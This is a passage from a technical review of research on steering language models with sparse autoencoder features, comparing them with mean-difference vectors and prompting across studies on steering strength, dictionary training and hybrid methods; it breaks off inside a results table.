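Simple trials had already shown that the model's output was sensitive to steering strength. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business had no obvious link to the tower. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish. Above 20, nearly all the output was repetitive gibberish. A strength of 20 is only about four times the feature's maximum activation, whereas Templeton and colleagues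 had clamped features in Claude to five or ten times their maximum.

The experimenters then tried a range of strengths on 50 Alpaca-Eval instructions, using AxBench's three ratings with GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge. Weak steering changed nothing. As the strength increased, the concept rating rose, and the instruction and fluency ratings dropped abruptly. At still higher strengths, the concept disappeared too, and the model produced strings like "E E E E E". The best strength was about half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer, or about twice the feature's recorded maximum, and only a narrow range around it was acceptable. The curve of overall scores was very noisy even with 50 instructions at each strength, and AxBench uses only five instructions to choose its steering factor.

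In a larger test with 400 instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model when prompted to refer to the tower in every response.

The three average ratings make the steered model look much better than it was. Their harmonic mean is

3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) ≈ 1.00

which is more than twice the score from averaging reply by reply, because the good ratings often fell on different replies. An average of 0.44 means that between 56% and 78% of the replies got at least one zero. If the experimenters had averaged the ratings first, as Arad and colleagues did in their rerun of AxBench, the same replies would have scored about as well as prompting does on Gemma-2-9B.

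They then made three changes:

- **Clamping.** At the strength that had worked best for addition, clamping raised the concept rating without lowering the other two.
- **Sampling.** They lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that the model has already used less likely. Repetition fell and fluency improved, but because they made both changes together, their separate effects are unknown.
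- **More features.** They steered with two features at once and then with eight, spread over layers 11 to 23, and used an automated search to tune the strengths jointly. This was only marginally better than steering with one feature. Fluency and relevance improved a little, while the concept rating fell slightly. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination.

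Near the end of their account, the experimenters mention that about 20% of prompts still led to a zero on at least one rating. This presumably describes the improved version, since at least 56% of prompts did so in the original. If so, the average score rose to at least 0.8. The experimenters still concluded that prompting was better.

### How far the two results on clamping conflict

AxBench's evidence on clamping is much broader, covering 500 concepts at each site, while the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama tested one concept with a hand-picked feature. The two results don't contradict each other. Clamping's win rate in AxBench was between 36% and 49%, so even allowing for ties it probably beat addition on a fair number of concepts, and the Eiffel Tower could easily have been one of them.

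The model may also matter. Llama 3.1 8B is closer in size to Gemma-2-9B, where clamping did almost as well as addition at the later layer. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped features on Gemma-2-9B, and their scores with Neuronpedia labels were close to AxBench's published scores for addition.

The Eiffel Tower experimenters suggest two reasons why clamping might help. It could stop the feature from becoming too strong once the reply is already about the tower, which would follow from the formula. It could also counteract other features that suppress the concept. The second reason is less convincing for standard clamping, because f is never negative, so clamping never pushes harder than addition towards the same target. Clamping also can't reverse anything that happens in later layers. In the version that clamps a direction, however, u·h can be negative, and clamping then pushes harder than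 addition.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models steered off topic with SAE features interrupted themselves with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B did this 3.8% of the time, and smaller models did it less often. Turning off 26 features linked to this behavior reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Such open resistance is too rare to explain why more than half of the first tower replies failed.

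### Why the useful range is narrow

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why there is a best strength at all. They analyze mean-difference vectors in a simplified transformer that turns h into a score for each token by a linear map. Adding αv then raises the score of token z by α times a fixed slope M(z), which is large for tokens that are much more likely in texts with the concept. The probability of token z changes at the rate

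p(z) × (M(z) − average slope)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token becomes more likely as long as its slope is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with steep slopes, which raises the average, so most tokens eventually fall behind it and become less likely again.

Here is an example with three tokens, whose slopes are 3 for "Golden", 2 for "bridge" and 0 for "the":

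| α | "Golden" | "bridge" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | under 1% |

"Bridge" peaks at around α = 1.7. With strong steering, the model would write "Golden" repeatedly, much as the steered Llama wrote "E". Steering is useful at strengths where words for the concept are likely but the model can still choose words like "the". The position of the peak also depends on the text so far, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed the main patterns on eleven language models but did not analyze SAE steering.

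Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured the range directly with 1.4 million steered replies. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts on three small models, and used up to 45 strengths. A language model judged whether each reply was under-steered, successful or over-steered. Success rose and then fell as strength increased, and was low throughout. Mean-difference vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of replies, depending on the model. For some concepts, replies went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, while others had a wide working range. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept.

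Fan and colleagues used mean-difference vectors and probes, so a narrow range is not unique to SAE features. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) finds a similar single peak for SAE features on a different task. In some settings, that paper's researchers chose a less effective strength because of side effects.

For the tower feature, strengths of 8 and 11 worked on different prompts. These are about 1.7 and 2.3 times its maximum, and only one of AxBench's 14 clamping factors, 2.0, lies between these multiples. If many Gemma features were equally sensitive, AxBench's coarse search could miss much of their useful range.

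### Predicting the strength from the dictionary

Calculating the right strength in advance would make this search unnecessary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do this using the geometry of the decoder directions. They defined the strength a feature needs as the smallest coefficient that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on a set of safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature's surroundings are, measured as its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary.

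Crowded features tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.546 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between directions. Adding a feature with strength α also pushes a neighbor with cosine similarity c by about αc, which helps if the neighbor also promotes refusal. The neighbors of features that were easy to steer with were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer with. A feature that is easy to steer with may therefore be less precise, because part of its effect comes from its neighbors. Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work.

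The correlation is too weak to replace a search over strengths. A regression on the geometric measures explained at most 7% of the variation in required strength on new features. The strongest correlation on Llama-3.1-8B was only −0.266, and there was essentially none among the features that worked on Qwen3-8B. The correlation also weakened in late layers. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the features did not reach the threshold at any strength tested. The right strength also depends on the goal, since the smallest strength that produces refusals may not be the one that best balances a concept against relevance and fluency.

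### How much better tuning could add

AxBench already searches for the best steering factor for each concept, so better tuning can help only if that search went wrong or one factor per concept isn't enough. The evidence that the search failed badly is weak, because Jørgensen and Hansen's more thorough search gave similar scores.

Using one strength per concept leaves some room for improvement. Fan and colleagues trained a predictor that reads the model's activations during the first few tokens and estimates which strengths will work for that prompt. Trying up to 20 of its suggestions for each prompt succeeded significantly more often than using the strength that had worked best for the same concept on other prompts. But this kind of search succeeds if any attempt works, so lucky samples raise its success rate, and a judge has to check each attempt.

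The Eiffel Tower experiment is the best available indication of what careful tuning can do for an SAE feature. With a hand-picked feature and a strength tuned on 50 instructions, steering's score was 26% of prompting's, compared with 18% at layer 20 and 13% at layer 31 for the SAE on Gemma-2-9B in AxBench. If the later changes did raise the score to at least 0.8, they closed at least 29% of the gap to prompting, though for only one concept. Part of that gain came from the lower temperature and the repetition penalty, which change how the model picks words rather than how the feature steers it. Wu and colleagues left out such penalties because they don't reflect how people normally use language models.

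None of this shows that tuning would make SAE features outperform mean-difference vectors. Those vectors also have a narrow working range and would probably benefit from a finer search and a repetition penalty too, but the Eiffel Tower experiment didn't test them. A fair comparison would also need a definition of equal strength. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of computing the same SAE intervention on grammar tasks. At equal vector length, one failed to reproduce 11 of the 175 changed answers that the other had produced. When the two were matched by the size of their effect on the output instead, it reproduced them all.

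## Studies that vary the dictionary

Better feature choices and finer tuning have raised SAE scores, but not to the level of prompting. The dictionaries themselves may be the problem, since an SAE learns its features without labels and without any check on what the model writes, and few may be good at changing the output. Researchers have looked into this by training dictionaries in different ways and steering with each.

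### Why training might not produce good steering directions

The training loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from a few features and doesn't depend on the model's output. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first varies by 10 between texts but barely affects the next token, while the second varies by 1 and sets the tone of the reply. Getting the first number wrong can add 100 to the squared error, compared with only 1 for the second. An SAE limited to one active feature will use it for the first number, which is almost useless for steering.

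The loss is also an average over tokens. A feature that removes a squared error of 4 on one token in 100 lowers the average by 0.04, but the same reduction on one token in 100,000 lowers it by 0.00004. Training therefore does little to make an SAE learn rare concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen speculate that this is one reason their method worked better when they dropped tags with few posts.

A concept that someone wants to steer toward may have no feature of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Which features an SAE learns also depends partly on chance. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on a very small model, Pythia-70M, changing only the random seed, and fewer than 2% of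 the features matched between runs. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) notes that many recent steering methods use labelled texts to select and weight several features. These methods therefore don't depend on a single feature for each concept.

Missing features can't explain AxBench's scores, though, because every concept there is the label of an existing feature.

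The methods that beat SAE features in AxBench used labelled examples of the target concept, whereas Google finished training the SAE before anyone had chosen a concept to test. But labelled examples are not enough to beat the SAE, since the probe and the supervised steering vector also used them and scored lower.

### Ninety dictionaries

Wang and colleagues trained the 90 SAEs used in their Δ Token Confidence test to find out whether dictionaries with more interpretable features steer better. The SAEs cover five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. Each has 16,384 features and was trained on the residual stream at a middle layer.

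To score a feature's interpretability, a language model reads 15 short passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a description. It then gets 14 unmarked passages, four that activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. The steering score is the average over 100 features per SAE, each used to steer output towards its own description.

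They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of dictionary pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Across the 4,005 pairs formed by 90 dictionaries, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). The dictionary with the more interpretable features therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation was stronger in sparser dictionaries. In the right-hand column, Wang and colleagues recomputed the steering scores using only features selected by Δ Token Confidence:

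| Active features per token | τ, all features | τ, selected features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero. Each row covers 15 dictionaries, five from each model, so differences between the models could create a correlation or hide one. The middle column averages 0.17, and the confidence interval for that average includes zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity itself, if sparser dictionaries are more interpretable and steer slightly better.

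Sparsity affects the interpretability score almost mechanically. With 820 active features per token, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens. If activations were independent, about two thirds of random 21-token passages would contain at least one activation of that feature. With 50 active features per token, only 6% would. The true shares are lower because the scoring ignores very weak activations. Scoring a dense dictionary means predicting many scattered activations from each description, which is much harder than recognizing a few strong ones.

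Over all 90 dictionaries, selecting the most effective features reduced the correlation between interpretability and steering score to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict which dictionaries steer best after this selection. The October 2025 version of their paper gives −0.07, but that figure relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the final steering score.

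The drop to 0.08 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interpretability score still averages all 100 features of a dictionary and may not describe the selected ones. The selected sets are also small, sometimes a single feature, which makes their steering scores noisy and pulls any correlation towards zero. If scores for different concepts have a standard deviation of 0.24, as in *Beyond Steering Vector*, the standard error is 0.024 for an average over 100 concepts and 0.14 for an average over three.

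Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test, on individual features. When they steered with only the most interpretable 10% of features, the average score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. Evidently, the most interpretable features are not generally the best for steering.

But this comparison has a bias of its own, which two of the paper's examples illustrate. A feature described as "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions" had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", scored 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 for steering. Almost any English reply contains words about actions, so the judge can give that feature credit even if steering does nothing. An answer about wooden tables, however, wouldn't normally contain the symbol pi. Vague descriptions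 predict activations poorly but are easy for a reply to match, which could explain some of the fall in steering scores among the most interpretable features.

### Sparsity and architecture

Jørgensen and Hansen also varied sparsity. They suspected that AxBench had put SAEs at a disadvantage by using the Gemma Scope dictionaries labeled on Neuronpedia, which have fairly many active features per token. Their main experiments used the sparsest available dictionaries, in which about 10 or 11 of roughly 131,000 features are active per token. When they repeated the steering with denser dictionaries, the scores hardly changed.

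Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a contrast with the findings of Wang and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things, and both results can be true. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a better predictor of steering among sparse dictionaries, which doesn't imply that sparse dictionaries steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best tag-feature pairs from each forum, so sparsity could still matter for a typical feature. Even so, AxBench's use of denser dictionaries probably isn't why its SAE scores were low.

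The architectures in the 90-SAE study differ mainly in how they decide which features are active. ReLU SAEs penalize the size of the activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, learn a threshold for each feature. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others. Gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. These are the average steering scores before any selection:

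| Architecture | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| BatchTopK | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| ReLU | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.113 | 0.133 |
| Gated | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.124 |

On Gemma-2-9B, TopK scored 0.061 higher than JumpReLU. Wang and colleagues steered that model at layer 20, where DiffMean led the SAE by 0.131 in AxBench. If the difference between architectures carried over to AxBench's concepts, changing the architecture might close almost half of DiffMean's lead. It would barely reduce prompting's lead, which is nearly 0.9 at the same layer. The comparison between architectures is rough, because each dictionary was steered towards its own features' descriptions and some sets may be easier than others.

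Wang and colleagues recommend BatchTopK because it did best after selection on two of the three models. ReLU scored higher on Gemma-2-9B. The selected scores are a weak basis for choosing an architecture because they depend on so few concepts.

### Testing the training objective

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between interpretability and steering to the training objective. To test this, they correlated both scores with two measures of reconstruction across the 90 SAEs: the share of variance the SAE explains, and how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

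| | τ with interpretability | τ with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Prediction with reconstructed activations | −0.43 | −0.24 |

The researchers point out that reconstruction is more closely related to interpretability than to steering, and take this as support for their explanation. They hardly discuss the fact that both correlations are negative. Dictionaries that reconstructed the activations more accurately were less interpretable and steered slightly worse.

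Sparsity is a simpler explanation. An SAE with more active features per token reconstructs better and tends to have less interpretable features, so varying sparsity would produce the negative correlations with interpretability regardless of how the objective affected steering. The steering scores are also noisy, which would weaken any correlation with them. All 90 SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations, so comparing them can't show what a different objective would achieve.

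The result gives a reason to doubt that better reconstruction will fix steering. For classification, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

Jedryszek and Crook changed the loss itself, though not in a way that rewards effects on the output. They added a penalty on the SAE's weights to a TopK design, which needs no separate sparsity penalty:

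‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

E contains the encoder directions and D contains the decoder directions. The decoder directions have a fixed length of one, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder. About 90% of the features collapsed during training.

They then steered Pythia-70M with 300 randomly chosen surviving features from each dictionary, using three prompts per feature and the same strength throughout. GPT-5.1 compared each steered reply with an unsteered one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. They tested only features for which they could get a valid description.

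| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Valid descriptions among 300 sampled | 300 | 185 |
| Successful replies | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Success rate if features without a description count as failures | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The success rate doubled only among features with a valid description. The bottom row may understate the success rate, since it counts the 115 untested features as failures and some of them might steer well, but it is the relevant row for anyone who has to find a feature by its description. The difference between 6.3% and 8.0% could easily be chance.

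The penalty also leaves far fewer features to choose from. At these rates, steering once with each surviving feature would succeed about 1,040 times without the penalty and about 136 times with it. Many of the 1,040 may be near-duplicates, but the smaller dictionary probably covers fewer concepts. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but did not test, that most of the benefit comes from the dictionary's smaller size, and that a dictionary of about 1,500 features trained without the penalty would perform similarly.

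The features that survived were more reproducible, with about 35% matching between random seeds, compared with under 2% before. Their interpretability scores also predicted steering success slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.14 instead of 0.06. The judge did not rate fluency or relevance, so the success rates can't be compared with AxBench scores. The model was also small and may not be representative.

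Jedryszek and Crook mention a more direct remedy, end-to-end training, which penalizes an SAE when its reconstruction changes the model's output. In the two-number example, this would favor the second number, which sets the tone. It still wouldn't train features specifically for steering, because it rewards them for affecting the output on ordinary text at ordinary strengths, while steering often pushes a feature well beyond its normal range.

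### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Dictionaries learned without labels may be useful for other tasks even if they are poor at steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Steering and detection both start with a known concept. For detection, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that classifiers built on SAE features did not consistently beat simple baselines.

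In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the goal is to find the relevant concept. For example, researchers might ask which concepts predict whether people click on a headline. They know what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts to check, whereas DiffMean requires someone to propose a concept first.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results on known concepts. In detection, a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it was made from. In steering, prompting does well because developers have trained models to follow instructions. Neither reason explains why DiffMean steers better than SAE features, because DiffMean also adds a direction to the activations and doesn't use an instruction. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving, and cite Arad and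 colleagues as an example.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more pessimistic. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAE-based classifiers did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new kinds of jailbreak (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). They also cited other negative results, including AxBench. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they still considered SAEs promising for discovery.

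They were unsure why the SAEs had failed. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe was drawing on many concepts. Or the model might represent it as one concept that the SAE had not learned. The same uncertainty applies to steering. A mean-difference vector for sarcasm may combine several concepts that a dictionary represents separately, in which case even a good dictionary would have no single feature to match it.

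Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with part of the team's reasoning. He thought even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. He also argued that when a method unrelated to interpretability wins, people should lower their expectations of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs in particular.

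On AxBench, prompting beats every method that adds a vector, whether or not the method uses a dictionary. By this argument, its lead is weak evidence about how SAEs learn their features. DiffMean's lead over SAE features is better evidence, and it is only about a tenth as large as prompting's.

Marks also thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in cases where people know which concept they care about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer it believes to be correct, or the answer it expects a human to believe. If the two answers are the same in every available example, the texts can't be split into two groups for DiffMean to compare, but a dictionary might still have a separate feature for each behavior. Another participant in the discussion doubted that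 such cases would be common if people put enough effort into collecting data.

AxBench can't settle that disagreement. Examples of its concepts are cheap to generate, so SAEs get no credit for working without them.

### Searching the whole dictionary

The studies above vary how an SAE learns its features, but they still use labels or indirect measures to choose which feature to steer with. A poor score could therefore mean either that the dictionary has no good steering direction for the concept or that the selection method missed it. Testing how well every feature steers, with the concepts fixed in advance and DiffMean run on the same concepts, would distinguish between these explanations.

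This would take a lot of computation, but it is possible. Steering with each feature in a dictionary of 16,384, at AxBench's 14 strengths and on five instructions, would produce about 1.15 million replies. Fan and colleagues generated more than that for their study of steering strength. The replies don't depend on the concept, so the same set could be used for all 500 AxBench concepts. Judging every reply against every concept would take more than 570 million ratings, but a simple text search could first discard replies clearly unrelated to a concept.

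The search would also need more than one round. If 1,000 features were loosely related to a concept, and steering with each produced a mention of it in one reply in five at any strength, the chance of five mentions in five replies would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Over 14,000 combinations of feature and strength, four or five would get a perfect score by luck. The leading candidates would need a second round with more instructions, and the winner would need a fresh set of instructions for its final score.

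Such a search helps the SAE a lot, because the judge's ratings are a form of labelled data about steering, which DiffMean never gets. If the best feature beat DiffMean, this would show that the dictionary contains good directions and that the difficulty is finding them, but not that unlabelled training is better than averaging labelled examples. If the best feature still lost, that would be strong evidence that the dictionary itself limits SAE steering.

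Two existing tests come close, since both searched whole dictionaries. But AxBench's SAE-A selected the feature that best detects a concept rather than the one that best steers towards it, and Jørgensen and Hansen chose their concepts after the search and did not run DiffMean on them.

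## Methods that combine dictionary features with supervised directions

Someone who has labelled examples of a concept can compute a mean-difference vector from them and use an SAE dictionary to improve it. Most of these hybrids beat a plain mean-difference vector on average. That doesn't yet show that dictionaries help, because several of the methods also changed other things, and few researchers compared their method with prompting.

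### Measuring what a vector does

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which appeared shortly before AxBench, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used an SAE to measure the effects of steering. They generated texts from a model with and without a steering vector, ran both sets back through the model, and recorded each feature's average activation. The difference between the two averages shows which features the vector makes more common in the text.

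Steering with a feature's decoder direction could have surprising results. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually come after such a month.

Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), looks for a vector that has the wanted effect. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, all of them decoder directions from a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map from a vector x to its predicted effects ŷ:

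ŷ = xM + b

Column Mⱼ describes how feature j responds to each number in x, and b contains the changes that occur whichever vector one adds. The steering vector for feature j is

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that raises feature j the most per unit length. The second removes a direction associated with the general effects of steering.

Suppose the map gives Mⱼ = (0.8, 0.6) for the bridge feature in the two-number stream, and the feature's decoder direction is (1, 0). Ignoring b, a push of 5 along the decoder direction raises the feature by 4 in the resulting text, while the same push along (0.8, 0.6) raises it by 5.

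Chalnev and colleagues tested nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, on base models that continued the words "I think". GPT-4o mini rated the texts for the topic and for coherence. The researchers averaged each rating, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two averages. (As in the AxBench rerun by Arad and colleagues, averaging first can flatter a method.)

SAE-TS averaged 0.360 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.217 for mean-difference vectors and 0.129 for single features. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.338, 0.253 and 0.218. But SAE-TS's lead over mean-difference vectors on the larger model came entirely from three topics (London, weddings and praise). Mean-difference vectors did slightly better on average on the other six.

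It isn't clear that SAE-TS works by avoiding side effects. Chalnev and colleagues also tried the pseudoinverse of M, the standard way to solve for a vector that raises one feature without changing the others. This scored an average of 0.120 on the 2B model, no better than steering with a single feature. They suggest that M is already biased toward directions with few side effects, because they had set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors based on how much it disturbed the model's predictions.

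### Filtering the difference between two groups of texts

SAE-TS steers towards one feature, which someone has to pick. With labelled texts, one could instead take the mean-difference vector, split it into features with the SAE, and throw away the irrelevant ones.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that passing a steering vector directly through an SAE gives misleading results. In a test on Gemma-2-2B with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, four of the vector's five most active features were also among the top five for a vector of zeros. The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's learned constants dominated the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because the subtraction used to compute it removes components that all normal activations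 share and that the constants are meant to offset.

The second problem is that SAE activations can't be negative. About half of the features that were active on the example texts were more active on the texts without the behavior, so they should count negatively. Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the texts before subtracting, which avoids both problems.

The guidebook example from earlier shows how such a filter works. The bridge texts were (5, 4), (6, 5) and (7, 6), and the others (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). The second number tracked travel writing, so the mean-difference vector, (4, 2), pushed towards guidebook prose as well as the bridge. Suppose the dictionary has a bridge feature that reads the first number and a travel feature that reads the second, both with a constant of −3:

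| | Bridge feature | Travel feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge texts | 2, 3, 4 (mean 3) | 1, 2, 3 (mean 2) |
| Other texts | 0, 0, 0 (mean 0) | 0, 0, 1 (mean 0.33) |
| Difference | 3 | 1.67 |

Decoding only the feature with the largest difference gives 3 × (1, 0), which points purely towards the bridge. Rescaling (4, 2) to length one before encoding it would have made both features zero.

The filter worked here because the bridge feature differed more between the groups than the travel-writing feature did. With texts from more flowery guidebooks, the travel-writing feature could have ranked first, and the filter would have discarded the bridge feature. A person could catch that mistake by reading the feature labels, but the calculation alone wouldn't reveal it.

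### Feature Guided Activation Additions

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of filter with the map from SAE-TS. Its method, FGAA, takes the difference between the two groups' average feature activations. It then drops features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. It keeps the one to eight remaining features with the largest positive differences, and uses the map to find a vector that should raise them all in proportion, rather than decoding them.

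They ran all four methods on the same nine topics:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

FGAA scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference vector on the smaller model. On the larger model, it led by 0.125, and the mean-difference vector scored higher on four of the nine topics.

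Most of the improvement over a single feature seems to come from the map. Replacing a feature with SAE-TS, which targets the same feature, added 0.225 on the 2B model and 0.120 on the 9B model. Selecting several features by labelled contrast added another 0.105 and 0.051. Soo and colleagues didn't test the filtered features without the map, so the filter's effect on its own could be larger or smaller.

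The comparison also favors FGAA in two ways. Its number of features was chosen separately for each topic by trying all eight values on that topic, while the other methods had no such setting. The example texts printed in the paper are also few and poorly matched. For conspiracy theories, there are ten short sentences on subjects such as secret elites and ten contrasting sentences, including a complaint about a phone battery. A mean-difference vector from these twenty sentences must be very noisy, so a filter has more to remove than it would with AxBench's 144 texts per concept.

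Even after filtering, some features look irrelevant. The largest for praise on Gemma-2-2B was labeled "Sentence starters and transitional phrases", and the fifth largest was about mathematical notation. The vector still steered well, scoring 0.591 for praise, compared with 0.170 for the mean-difference vector.

Strong steering reduced general performance with every method. On the 2B model, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed near normal up to a strength of about 50 and then fell sharply. FGAA's vector for love worked best at a strength of 80, which is above the point where scores began to fall.

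Soo and colleagues didn't compare FGAA with prompting, and Chalnev and colleagues didn't compare SAE-TS with it either. Both groups used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so prompting would have been a weak baseline.

### Amplifying features inside the mean-difference vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, keep the whole mean-difference vector and turn up the relevant parts of it. They score each feature by the gap between its average activations in the two groups, divided by the sum of its variances within the groups. They then multiply the activations of the k best features by a factor m, rebuild every activation with the reconstruction error added back, and compute the mean difference as usual. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

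w′ = w + (m − 1) Σ Δⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected features and Δⱼ is the difference in feature j's average activation.

In the example, the bridge feature scores 4.5 and the travel feature 1.9, so with k = 1 the method selects the bridge feature. With m = 10, the vector changes from (4, 2) to (4, 2) + 9 × 3 × (1, 0) = (31, 2). The push towards guidebook prose stays the same size, but falls from 50% to about 6% of the push towards the bridge.

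This is a clean test of the dictionary's contribution, since both vectors come from the same texts and enter the model in the same way. Success here means the share of 50 prompts on which the output matched the concept, minus the share without steering. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Concept | Mean difference | With amplified features |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% |
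| Short-sighted choices | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% |
| Average | 19.0% | 25.7% |

The same treatment raised a linear probe's average from 9.7% to 18.7%, so the amplified probe only caught up with the untreated mean difference.

All six concepts improved, but the method had more settings to tune than the plain vector, which had only the steering strength. Zhao and colleagues also explored 35 combinations of k and m. With 50 prompts and a true success rate of 25%, the best of 35 independent tries would overstate that rate by about 13 points on average. The tries here would share prompts and most of the vector, so the overstatement would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the 6.7-point gain if the researchers tuned on the test prompts. They did not test prompting.

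### Building a vector from many features

Other methods replace the dense vector with a sum of features that differ between the two groups. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests four rules for choosing the features and a way to improve all four. The simplest rule takes the k features with the largest differences in average activation and weights each feature's decoder direction by its average activation, so the result is close to a filtered mean-difference vector.

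The improvement addresses feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar features, some of which may rank low even though they steer well. The method works down the ranking, adding each feature and its most similar neighbors from the top 2k, until it has k features in total. It multiplies each neighbor's usual strength by the neighbor's cosine similarity to the closest feature picked by rank.

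The tests covered three tasks. In the first, the model had to trust a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training. The other two were writing positively about films and avoiding toxic language. The numbers are success rates in percent:

| Method | Llama-2-7B: passage | Films | Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B: passage | Films | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
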